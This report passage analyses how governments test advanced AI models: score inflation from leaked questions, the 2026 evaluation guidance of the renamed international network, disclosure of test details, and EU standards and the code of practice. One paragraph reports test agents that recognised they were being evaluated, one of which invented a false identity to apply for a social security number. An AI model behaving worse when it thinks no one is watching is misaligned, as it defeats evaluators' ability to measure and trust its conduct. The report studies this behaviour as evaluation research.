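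Test questions that leak into a model's training data can inflate its score. Suppose a model would normally get 55% of 200 questions right, but has memorised the answers to 30 of them. It gets those 30 and 55% of the remaining 170, or about 62% overall, which would lift it over a 60% threshold. The institutes put the prompts from the February exercise on a public website, where anyone can check them and any developer can train on them. France kept its own set of 13,000 hacking prompts internal, which protects the questions but prevents outsiders from judging them. Developing countries that have asked for open tests would have to accept one of these drawbacks.

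Tests also stop distinguishing between models. In the 2024 pilot, all three institutes measured maths scores between 94.8% and 96.4%, and they acknowledged that the test was probably too easy for current models. A much better model could have scored only about 4 points higher. Cybench had the opposite problem in July 2025, when both models solved only about one puzzle in ten. A common test is most useful when models score in the middle of the range, so governments would need to replace it regularly and work out how the old and new scores compare.

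A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the English-language tests of the July exercise, graders found at least two such cases for the larger agent and five for the smaller one. One agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while remarking that people should use such "simulations" responsibly. These cases make up at most a few per cent of the 156 tasks, and badly designed tools explain many of them, but the count includes only agents that mentioned their suspicion. It is also unclear how to correct the scores, because these agents behaved worse when they thought nothing was real, but another model might behave better if it thinks someone is watching.

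The last difficulty is that a score may measure something other than danger. The smaller agent scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English on handling sensitive information. The Canadian team looked more closely and concluded that the agents were less able to follow harmful instructions and use the tools in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

The same problem affected *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which put 100 harmful requests to a small Llama model in English and five other languages. A quarter of the requests concerned copyright, and the researchers had to leave them out of the results. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. A regulator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the model respected copyright better in Yoruba.

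Singapore and South Korea have tried to make their tests more realistic. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they followed up the July exercise with 12 routine tasks and looked for five types of data leak, such as sending internal information to an outsider. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes agents that schedule meetings, handle refunds and help new employees join a company, using imitations of real email, calendar and database services. These tasks should predict an agent's behaviour in an office better than puzzles do, but what counts as confidential may differ between offices in, for example, Seoul and Nairobi.

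### What a shared protocol would remove

If two laboratories follow the same detailed protocol, some of these differences disappear, while others become harder to see.

| Cause of different results | Effect of a shared protocol |
|---|---|
| Software, length limits, temperature | Removes the difference |
| Model version | Removes it if both laboratories can obtain exactly the same version |
| Prompts, tools, counting of attempts | Removes it once countries agree whose use of the model they are imitating |
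| Automated graders | Makes the laboratories agree, perhaps on a wrong mark |
| Human graders | Reduces it through clearer rules and more cross-checking |
| Translation and local law | Reduces translation errors but not differences in law |
| Sampling error | Gives both laboratories the same unrepresentative questions |
| Leaked questions and recognised tests | Leaves the problem in place, and makes leaks worse if everyone publishes the test |

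The Network has some evidence that protocols work. In the hacking tests of February 2025, the members agreed on the prompts and used common software from the start. They found that this saved the time they had needed after the pilot to reconcile results. It took only a fairly modest agreement, since no member had to change its law or accept a threshold.

However, laboratories that all use the same test can all miss the same error, as happened with the facial analysis tests that Joy Buolamwini described in Geneva. In the 2024 pilot, the teams found the fault in their methods because their scores differed. Governments that adopt a common test would be wise to keep paying some laboratories to test the same models in another way.

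A protocol also doesn't settle who runs the test. Adan and colleagues examined every member's role in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models themselves. Several other members also ran tests, but there is no public record of model runs by Kenya, the Network's only African member, or by Canada. The records don't show whether the two countries chose this division of work. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, but the tests ran on Singapore's platform, with automated graders that were among the least reliable in that language. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead the work on at least one type of harm, and set the scoring for it. They also recommend checking automated graders separately in every language.

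## The evaluation guidance the institutes published in 2026

The joint tests had shown that competent laboratories can easily get different scores for the same model. In 2026 the institutes that ran the tests, whose Network had by then dropped "safety" from its name, began to write guidance on how to test a model well.

### A new name for the Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in early December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. NIST, the US standards institute, removed the word from the name of its AI Safety Consortium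 in May 2026. The National (2026) reported that NIST wanted the new name to reflect wider goals, including innovation and adoption, and to fit President Trump's AI action plan.

Members gave different accounts of what the Network's new name meant. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and the interim head of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) promised rigorous and practical ways of testing. Neither mentioned safety. The American member, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described a more national purpose in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), writing that it takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values,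 and counter authoritarian influence".

The new name suits the Network's existing work, since it had warned readers not to treat its joint tests as a sign that a model was safe or unsafe. But the name also lowers expectations, because people who expect a safety institute to tell them whether a model is safe will expect only a number from a measurement institute.

### Eight agreements and five open questions

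In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed in San Diego. The left column of the table summarises the eight points in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the right column gives an example of what each point leaves the evaluator to decide.

| Agreed | Still up to the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Set a clear objective before testing | What the objective is |
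| Report methods openly enough for others to repeat the test | Which details are too dangerous to publish |
| Set up the model to suit the purpose | Whether to measure best performance or ordinary use |
| Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts | How many transcripts to read |
| Describe each evaluation separately | How to lay out the report |
| Make the main findings clear to non-specialists | Which findings are the main ones |
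| Strengthen validity, for example with estimates of uncertainty | How much uncertainty is acceptable |
| Consider different languages and cultures | Which ones |

Few competent testers would object to anything in the left column, which helps explain why ten members could agree on it. CAISI called the result a "preliminary consensus" and noted that it reflected much of CAISI's own work.

Members left five questions open. Some evaluators start from a risk model, an account of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm, but the Network didn't settle whether everyone should. It also didn't agree on what to prioritise when time and money are short, what information to share, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

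The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough is "not straightforward".

The institutes did not include thresholds that a model should have to meet in either their list of agreements or their list of five unsolved questions.

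Individual members have since published their own answers to several of the questions. The French institute wrote about priorities, Canada's about disclosure and Singapore's about testing whole systems. These posts are useful, but each gives one institute's view, not a position all ten have agreed on.

### From objective to debugging

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It covers automated evaluations, where software (often itself an AI model) marks the answers. It assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests instead of writing new ones.

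Much of the guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI had released as a draft in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary practices, mainly for technical staff. The Network refers to the draft about ten times and adds more specific advice, especially on elicitation. Ten governments have based their first common guidance on one member's draft. This saved time, but it gives some support to Pakistan's complaint in Geneva that a few national institutes set the benchmarks for everyone else.

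Suppose a ministry hires an evaluator to find out whether a model's knowledge of chemistry is a cause for concern. The evaluator first has to state the purpose of the test and define the construct, the ability the test should measure. "Knows graduate-level chemistry" and "can help someone make a dangerous substance" are different constructs. A multiple-choice exam may measure the first well and the second badly, because a model can know the facts and still give useless laboratory advice. The Network asks evaluators to justify the link between the test and the construct, and to measure separate skills separately.

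The evaluator then surveys existing tests, reads some of their questions and avoids any test that is too easy, too short or likely to have leaked. The Network also warns that automation favours abilities that software can mark easily. In this case the evaluator may be tempted to choose the multiple-choice exam only because a written laboratory plan is harder to grade.

The next step is the protocol, which sets out the questions, prompts, model settings and scoring. It should resemble real use as closely as is practical and fit the evaluator's budget.

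Elicitation comes next, and evaluators usually do it by trial and error with prompts and settings. An evaluator who tries 30 prompts and reports the best result will probably pick a prompt that happened to suit those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with the first set, typically two to five questions, then uses 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

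This prevents one error but makes the final score less precise. A test of 200 questions would leave 40 to 60 for the final score. For a model that gets 60% right, the margin of error would rise from about 7 points on the full test to between 12 and 15 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says very large tests don't need such a big tuning set. But many tests of dangerous capabilities are small, and their evaluators may have to choose between eliciting the model's abilities well and measuring them precisely.

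When the evaluation is ready, the evaluator tries a few questions before paying to run the whole set. The evaluator also records the model version, provider, settings and full answers. Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary because of how the provider processes requests.

Debugging continues throughout the evaluation. The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures, and looks for signs that the model has cheated, for example by finding the answers online, or has detected that it is being tested. The evaluator should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a provider may be running a degraded copy of the model. This check is sensible, but evaluators who investigate only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to miss errors that make the results match.

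### Same marking, different prompts

Under the guidance, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for all the models they compare, since otherwise the scores partly reflect differences in grading. Prompts and settings can differ between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Suppose model X answers 70% of a set of questions correctly when it sees only the question, and 60% when the prompt also tells it to work step by step. Model Y scores 55% and 75%. X leads by 15 points if both models see only the question, but Y leads by 5 if each gets the prompt that suits it best. A shop whose customers type short questions should choose X. A government worried about what a skilled criminal could achieve should be more concerned about Y, and could miss this if it gave both models the same prompt.

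This reasoning is sound, but it makes a common threshold harder to apply. If a law covers any model that can reach 60% with suitable prompting, regulators have to decide how hard a laboratory must try before it reports that a model can't reach that score. The Network asks evaluators to document every change they make to a prompt so that others can judge whether they tried hard enough, but it doesn't set a minimum effort.

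The rule on marking is also narrow. The Network wants results to be comparable "across models, versions, or time points", but doesn't mention comparisons between laboratories. In the earlier example, Country A gave half a point for each half-finished hacking task and Country B gave nothing. Each country could follow the guidance by applying its own rule to every model, and they would still report 62% and 48% for the same set of answers.

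The guidance would, however, help A and B understand the difference between their scores. Evaluators who follow it keep full logs, so A could send B the model's answers, and B could mark them again by its own rule and get 48% instead of A's 62%. B could not do this with only the headline score. The two countries would still have different scoring rules, but they would know exactly how much of their disagreement came from those rules.

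### What the guidance leaves out

*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) also lists the kinds of evaluation that the Network excluded. The table gives the main ones.

| Left out | The question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Red-team tests | Can an attacker get round the safeguards? |
| Agent tests | What can the model do with tools, over a long task? |
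| Expert assessment | Can it do specialised work to a professional standard? |
| Propensity tests | How likely is it to behave in a certain way? |
| Human uplift studies | How much more can people do with it than with, say, an internet search? |

Governments need these tests for the dangers that ministers named in Seoul in 2024. To find out whether a model would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators would ideally run an uplift study and ask experts to assess the results. To find out whether it might escape human oversight, they would need to test it as an agent and see what it tends to do. An automated exam can offer early evidence on the first danger, since a model that can't answer biology questions is unlikely to be much help, but it can't show how much a real person would gain from using the model.

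The Network had practical reasons to start with automated tests. They are comparatively cheap, and it expects them to be among the first that new evaluators run. It directs readers to existing guidance on agent tests and uplift studies, and notes that many of its own recommendations also apply to agents.

The Network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results either. NIST's draft has three parts, on choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance has sections matching the first two but not the third, although it does tell evaluators to report uncertainty. Interpretation is far from settled in the United States too, where NIST lists how to "appropriately interpret and act on" evaluation results among its open questions.

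### Whether methods have to come first

The guidance supports the view that governments have agreed on method but not on criteria. Even on method, it doesn't reach the third of the six steps described at the start, shared test methods. It explains how to choose a test but doesn't name one that everyone should use, so two institutes could follow every recommendation and never run the same test. Its only numerical targets concern how to divide up the questions.

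Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) describes setting pass marks as a common difficulty "in the absence of a universal standard", and suggests two ways to manage without one. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and retest until none remain. They can also compare the system with its previous version, with human performance or with similar products.

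Both methods help a company decide whether to launch a product, but neither would lead two governments to the same verdict. The governments would first have to agree on which failures are unacceptable and how many tests are enough. The number of tests matters because a system that leaks data 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without a leak (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As described earlier, comparing a system with its predecessor can also let risk build up through a series of small increases.

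Singapore's argument is about finished systems, such as a customer service chatbot, where the right threshold depends on the setting. A bank and a hospital, for example, may need different limits on invented answers. The argument is weaker for the most severe risks, because the two have no reason to want different limits on help with biological weapons.

The best defence of the Network is that methods have to come before thresholds. A threshold of 60% means little when three institutes can give the same maths test to the same model and get three different scores. If governments fixed a number now, they might reward whichever laboratory did least to draw out its model's capabilities. The guidance can also influence regulation without containing a threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the Network points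 out.

The Network writes that the areas it left out "may be addressed in future publications", and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention. In November 2026 the American centre released a draft on uplift, one of the areas left out, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and it is taking comments until 22 February. The Network's first guidance appeared about six months after the American draft that it built on. If guidance on uplift follows the same route, a common version could appear within a year or so.

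(The "SI" in the title stands for superintelligence. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "AI", as Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports. The American centre has accordingly become CAISSI. The other members of the Network still write "AI", so even the first of the six steps, a shared vocabulary, now needs a little maintenance.)

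Every document announced so far is about methods. The Network's remark about future publications comes right after its list of missing test types, so it may not cover interpretation. Some American work moves away from common tests altogether. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". Better methods would make it easier to agree on thresholds, but no one would be obliged to seek agreement.

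According to UK AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. Deciding which results would change the next step means setting at least a rough threshold, so evaluators can't put off that choice entirely. If the French and Japanese institutes each set a threshold for the same model, they may well choose different numbers, and nothing in the Network's guidance would help them choose between the two.

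### How much evaluators should publish

In the San Diego agreements, members promise to make it possible for others to repeat an evaluation, but they haven't agreed on what evaluators should share. A second laboratory can't repeat a test about weapons without the questions and correct answers, which may amount to instructions for making a weapon. If evaluators publish the questions from a test on harmless subjects, developers may train their models on them.

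*What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's institute and published by the country's innovation ministry (ISED), treats openness as the starting point. At a minimum, evaluators should explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold dangerous data, techniques for getting around safeguards, and test questions that would lose their value if developers trained on them.

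How much they reveal should depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand and assess the results, with invented sample questions replacing the real ones if necessary. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more sensitive material under controls, and the developer might need full details of any weakness to fix it.

The institute also recommends keeping part of each test secret. Suppose an evaluator publishes 100 of its 500 questions and hides the rest. If a later model gets 90% of the published questions right but only 60% of comparable hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published ones, and 60% is the better estimate of its ability. Evaluators still debate how much to hide. The institute thinks the hidden share has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate many similar ones for training.

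This arrangement could work well between Countries A and B if both belong to the Network, since they could exchange the hidden questions privately and repeat each other's tests. It would help Country C less. The Canadian institute gives the Network's members as an example of government bodies that could receive sensitive findings, and only ten governments and offices belong. C would see a description of the test and some invented questions, and would have to take the result on trust, which is what developing countries objected to in Geneva. Admitting C to the trusted group would solve that problem but make a leak more likely.

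The conflict is weakest for ordinary public benchmarks and strongest for tests on weapons and hacking, where governments most need to check one another's work. Common criteria would add to it, because a developer that knows both the test and the pass mark can train specifically to pass. The Canadian institute warns that standards that are too rigid can encourage gaming. Governments could publish the threshold and the scoring rules while keeping the questions secret, as schools do with exams, but they would then need an examiner they all trust.

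### A roadmap on the OECD's website

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which the OECD hosts without endorsing its views, connects this work to interoperability. The gap is the difference between what current tests can show and what governments and companies need to know. The five steps are to balance standard tests with customised ones, to test throughout an AI system's life, to train qualified examiners, to adapt tests to each company's role, and to develop tests through an efficient process that includes views from around the world.

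The roadmap treats standardised evaluation as a way to achieve interoperability, whereas most of the proposals in Geneva treated the two as separate tasks or began with paperwork. If two countries use much the same test, a company can run it once and use the result in both, even if one country requires the test by law and the other leaves it voluntary.

This is a realistic benefit, and it doesn't depend on a common threshold. The difficulty is in the first step, because standard tests save money by being the same everywhere, while customised tests are more accurate because they fit local languages, laws and uses. The roadmap recommends balancing the two but gives no rule for doing so.

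## Europe's attempt to write binding test standards

The European Union has spent more than three years trying to strike this balance in documents with legal force. Its 27 members already share one law, the AI Act, and one court that makes the final rulings on its meaning, so they should find it easier to agree on common criteria than the governments that met in Seoul or Geneva.

### From a legal duty to a technical standard

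The AI Act sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or policing. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Engineers can't test a system against a requirement that vague, so the EU leaves the details to harmonised standards, as it has done for other products since 1985.

The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, for a standard, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, writes a draft. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and national standards bodies from 34 European countries (Euronews, 2025) normally vote on it twice. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

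Citation gives a standard its legal weight. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means the authorities have to prove that the company's system breaks the rules. A company may instead show compliance in its own way, but it then has to make the case itself. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act, like the crosswalks described earlier but with legal consequences.

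The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Accuracy and robustness come closest to common evaluation criteria because they concern how well a system performs and handles errors.

### Two missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). The second deadline was never realistic, since CEN and CENELEC had already told Euronews in April that the work would run into 2026.

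Slides in a Council of the EU working paper give three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the Commission's scientists, had warned in 2024 that the committee was struggling to agree even on which documents to write and what they should cover. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

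In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, it could skip the second vote, according to the European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

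*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reported that several committee members had warned this could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as "exceptional", according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). The critics had a point, since a standards body's value lies largely in securing broad agreement. If a few experts settle the text, there is little reason for the Commission not to write it instead. The Act allows the Commission to do so through "common specifications", but in its reply to the Ombudsman the Commission said it had no plans to use them and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

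The EU changed the law's timetable instead. In late 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should start only once standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). Under that plan, a committee that includes the companies the law regulates could have delayed these rules until the backstop dates by working slowly. Parliament and the member states kept only the fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, signed on 8 July 2026, cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for the postponement.

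| | Original date | Later date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | August 2025, then end of 2026 | One cited, on quality management |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Not yet in application |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in application |
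| Enforcement of rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Under way, with no standards requested as of October |

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The postponement helps companies that would otherwise have had to comply without knowing how, but the committee still has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means.

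### The first standard to be cited

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard that has completed the whole procedure. The national bodies' formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC announced the standard's publication in July. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, 18 months after the first deadline.

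EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring them. A hiring software company that follows the standard would decide, for instance, who approves a new version and which records to keep. The standard has little effect on such companies for now because Article 17 won't apply to hiring software until December 2027, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything". Even after that date, a company could meet the standard in full and still not know whether its software was accurate enough to satisfy Article 15.

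The Commission's checklist for assessing standards shows how far a quality management standard is from a common test. According to the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The standard should also set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard is mostly about the company, but so is Article 17, so the drafters are hardly to blame. The standards for the products themselves are still missing.

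### Process standards and measurable limits

A process standard sets out how a company should choose, run and document its tests, while a measurable limit fixes the result the product must achieve. Two companies can follow a process standard fully and still have different pass marks.

The Joint Research Centre expects the accuracy standard to set mainly general requirements, because standards may not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. These requirements should ensure that the metrics and thresholds a company selects are "demonstrably appropriate". Narrower standards for systems that process language or images would add more specific requirements.

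Requiring the same minimum accuracy of every AI system would work badly. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a specialist job and 100 of them are suitable. A program that rejects everybody is right about 9,900 people, so it is 99% accurate even though it finds no suitable applicants. Another program finds 90 of the 100 suitable people but also lets through 300 unsuitable ones. It makes 310 mistakes, so it is only 96.9% accurate, but it leaves a manageable 390 applications for a person to read. A law that required 98% accuracy would allow the first program and ban the second.

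A better measure for this job is the share of suitable applicants that the program misses, but someone still has to decide what share is acceptable. One company might accept missing 10 in 100 and another 30. Under a process standard, both could be presumed to comply if each documented its justification well. To set a measurable limit, the committee would have to decide how to weigh an employer's time against an applicant's chances.

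*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that standards committees usually avoid settling hard normative questions, and that scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates or trade-offs across different uses of AI. The Act also encourages the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. These could give regulators better figures, but someone would still have to decide what score is good enough.

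*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the Act's robustness requirement, notes that the Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. This keeps the system manageable for companies with many products. It also makes the standards less likely to contain numbers, because no single figure would suit a hiring program, a power grid and a border camera.

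### Risks to companies and risks to people

The committee could have saved time by adopting existing standards from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The EU prefers to use international standards where they fit. The obvious candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation.

The Commission examined it and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because of "foundational differences" over what risk means and what a management system is for. The Joint Research Centre explains that the international standards mostly protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In the hiring example, an employer that overlooks ten suitable applicants still fills the post, so the error is barely a risk to the employer, but it may be a serious risk to the applicants, especially if the program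 rejected them because of their sex or ethnic origin.

BSI (2026), the British standards body, told companies that neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, provides the strategy for regulatory compliance that Article 17 requires.

People who write product standards have long experience with physical safety, but fundamental rights are new to them. A test can show whether a machine's guard keeps a hand away from the blade, but there is no such obvious test for discrimination. Any numerical limit on discrimination would also have to favour one measure of fairness over another, and the two can conflict, as they did in the earlier example of 200 job applicants.

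The drafters can still borrow from ISO on some subjects. The Joint Research Centre sees useful material in international work on transparency and robustness, and in the established ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security. Borrowing seems to work best where companies and the public want the same thing, such as systems that are hard to hack.

The EU's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 makes interoperability harder. A company in Singapore or Brazil that already follows the standard has some of what it needs to comply in Europe, but it can't use its certificate to claim the presumption of conformity. The EU decided that a separate standard was better than a common one with the wrong purpose. That choice is defensible, and it suggests that even agreement on management procedures depends on whom the rules are meant to protect.

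### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission replied that a survey begun in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is hard for outsiders to check because the results are on a restricted platform, and the membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission holds no official statistics on the subject.

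A head count is also a poor measure of influence. The work takes years, and a large company can afford to send someone to every meeting. The EU helps fund groups that represent other interests. Its grants for standards work, including work unrelated to AI, average €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the trade union confederation. Such groups do have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes ANEC as a contributor from the beginning.

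The Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. That is a reasonable argument against the rules, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know which committee members work for AI providers.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission takes this to mean that a standard becomes law only once it is cited, and that the public therefore has no similar right to see the drafts or minutes that show how the criteria were reached. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how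 AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Process standards suit companies because they let each company choose a metric on which its product does well. But the standards could have contained few limits even without industry's influence. The Commission's own scientists, who have no product to sell, also doubted that a standard could set a threshold for every system.

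### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU took a faster route for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in less than a year, with contributions from companies, academics and civil society. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter deals with severe risks, and it concerns only developers of the most advanced models.

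The safety chapter makes three main demands of a model evaluation:

- **Internal validity:** the test has to measure the risk in a scientifically sound way. A developer can show this with a large enough sample, for example, and by keeping the test questions out of the model's training data.
- **External validity:** the results have to be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The developer can document how the test differs from real use.
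- **Reproducibility:** another team that uses the same data, code and conditions should get consistent results.

Developers must also draw out the model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. These requirements address most of the faults that the government institutes found in their joint tests. They resemble the advice the Network published a year later, but a developer that signs the code commits to following them.

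The code lets developers set their own thresholds. For each severe risk, a company must define and justify "tiers" that are measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Suppose two companies test for hacking with the same 40 professional-level puzzles. One sets its critical tier at 10 solved puzzles and the other at 20. A model that solves 12 would reach the first company's critical tier but not the second's, even if both companies ran the test flawlessly.

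The AI Act contains one firm number for these models. It presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Lawmakers could agree on this threshold because anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds it. But the threshold is based on the computation used in training rather than how dangerous the model is, and it only determines which companies have to run the tests.

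Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. It still accepted the rules on testing, perhaps because it kept control of its own thresholds.

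A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. The July amendments removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU.

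The rules behind the code became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and the Commission can now demand information, test a model itself and impose fines. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). So far, though, the detailed help for companies has included more procedure. The European Commission's October report on responsibility for risk contains a checklist for dividing up that responsibility within a company and covers the duty to promote a "healthy risk culture".

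### Whether legal force produced common criteria

An optimist can point out that Europe has achieved more than the Seoul ministers, who named nobody to draft their thresholds and got none. The Commission named a drafter, set dates and kept the power to write the rules itself. National bodies from 34 countries then approved a standard with legal effect, and most of the leading American developers accepted detailed rules on how to test their models. Europe also has a court that can settle disputes about what the law means, which no government can offer in Geneva.

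However, the deadlines had little force, because the EU moved the date on which the law would apply when the drafters missed them. So far, the Europeans have agreed only on how a company should organise itself and how it should run a test. The code gets part of the way to shared test methods, one of the six steps described at the start, because it sets conditions for a good test but doesn't name one. Neither the code nor EN 18286 comes close to setting a shared threshold.

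This second reading fits the evidence better, but it may understate what procedure can achieve. A company that has to choose a threshold, justify it and show it to a regulator is in a weaker position than one that never wrote a number down. If the Commission finds that one developer's tier for hacking is far looser than its competitors', it can ask why, and after enough such cases the acceptable range may become clear without negotiation. Courts and regulators often give meaning to vague words like "appropriate" in this way. However, the process would take years, during which AI models would keep changing every few months.

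The EU also made the task harder by starting with high-risk systems, which range from exam software to medical devices and are too varied for a single limit to make much sense. It hasn't yet asked for standards on the most advanced models. A common threshold would make more sense there because a few companies face the same small set of severe risks, although the tests are less mature. The accuracy standards for language and image systems will be a better guide to what the committee can do. If one of them sets a required result for even one type of product, and the Commission cites it, Europe will have agreed on a pass mark for the first time.

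## The G7 proposal for a US-led standards forum and China's alternative

Unlike Europe's drafters, the G7 countries have no single law or court to fall back on. Even so, at the group's annual summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the heads of several AI companies asked them to agree on standards for testing frontier models. Days earlier, America's allies had learned how quickly they could lose access to American models.

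### Lunch in Évian

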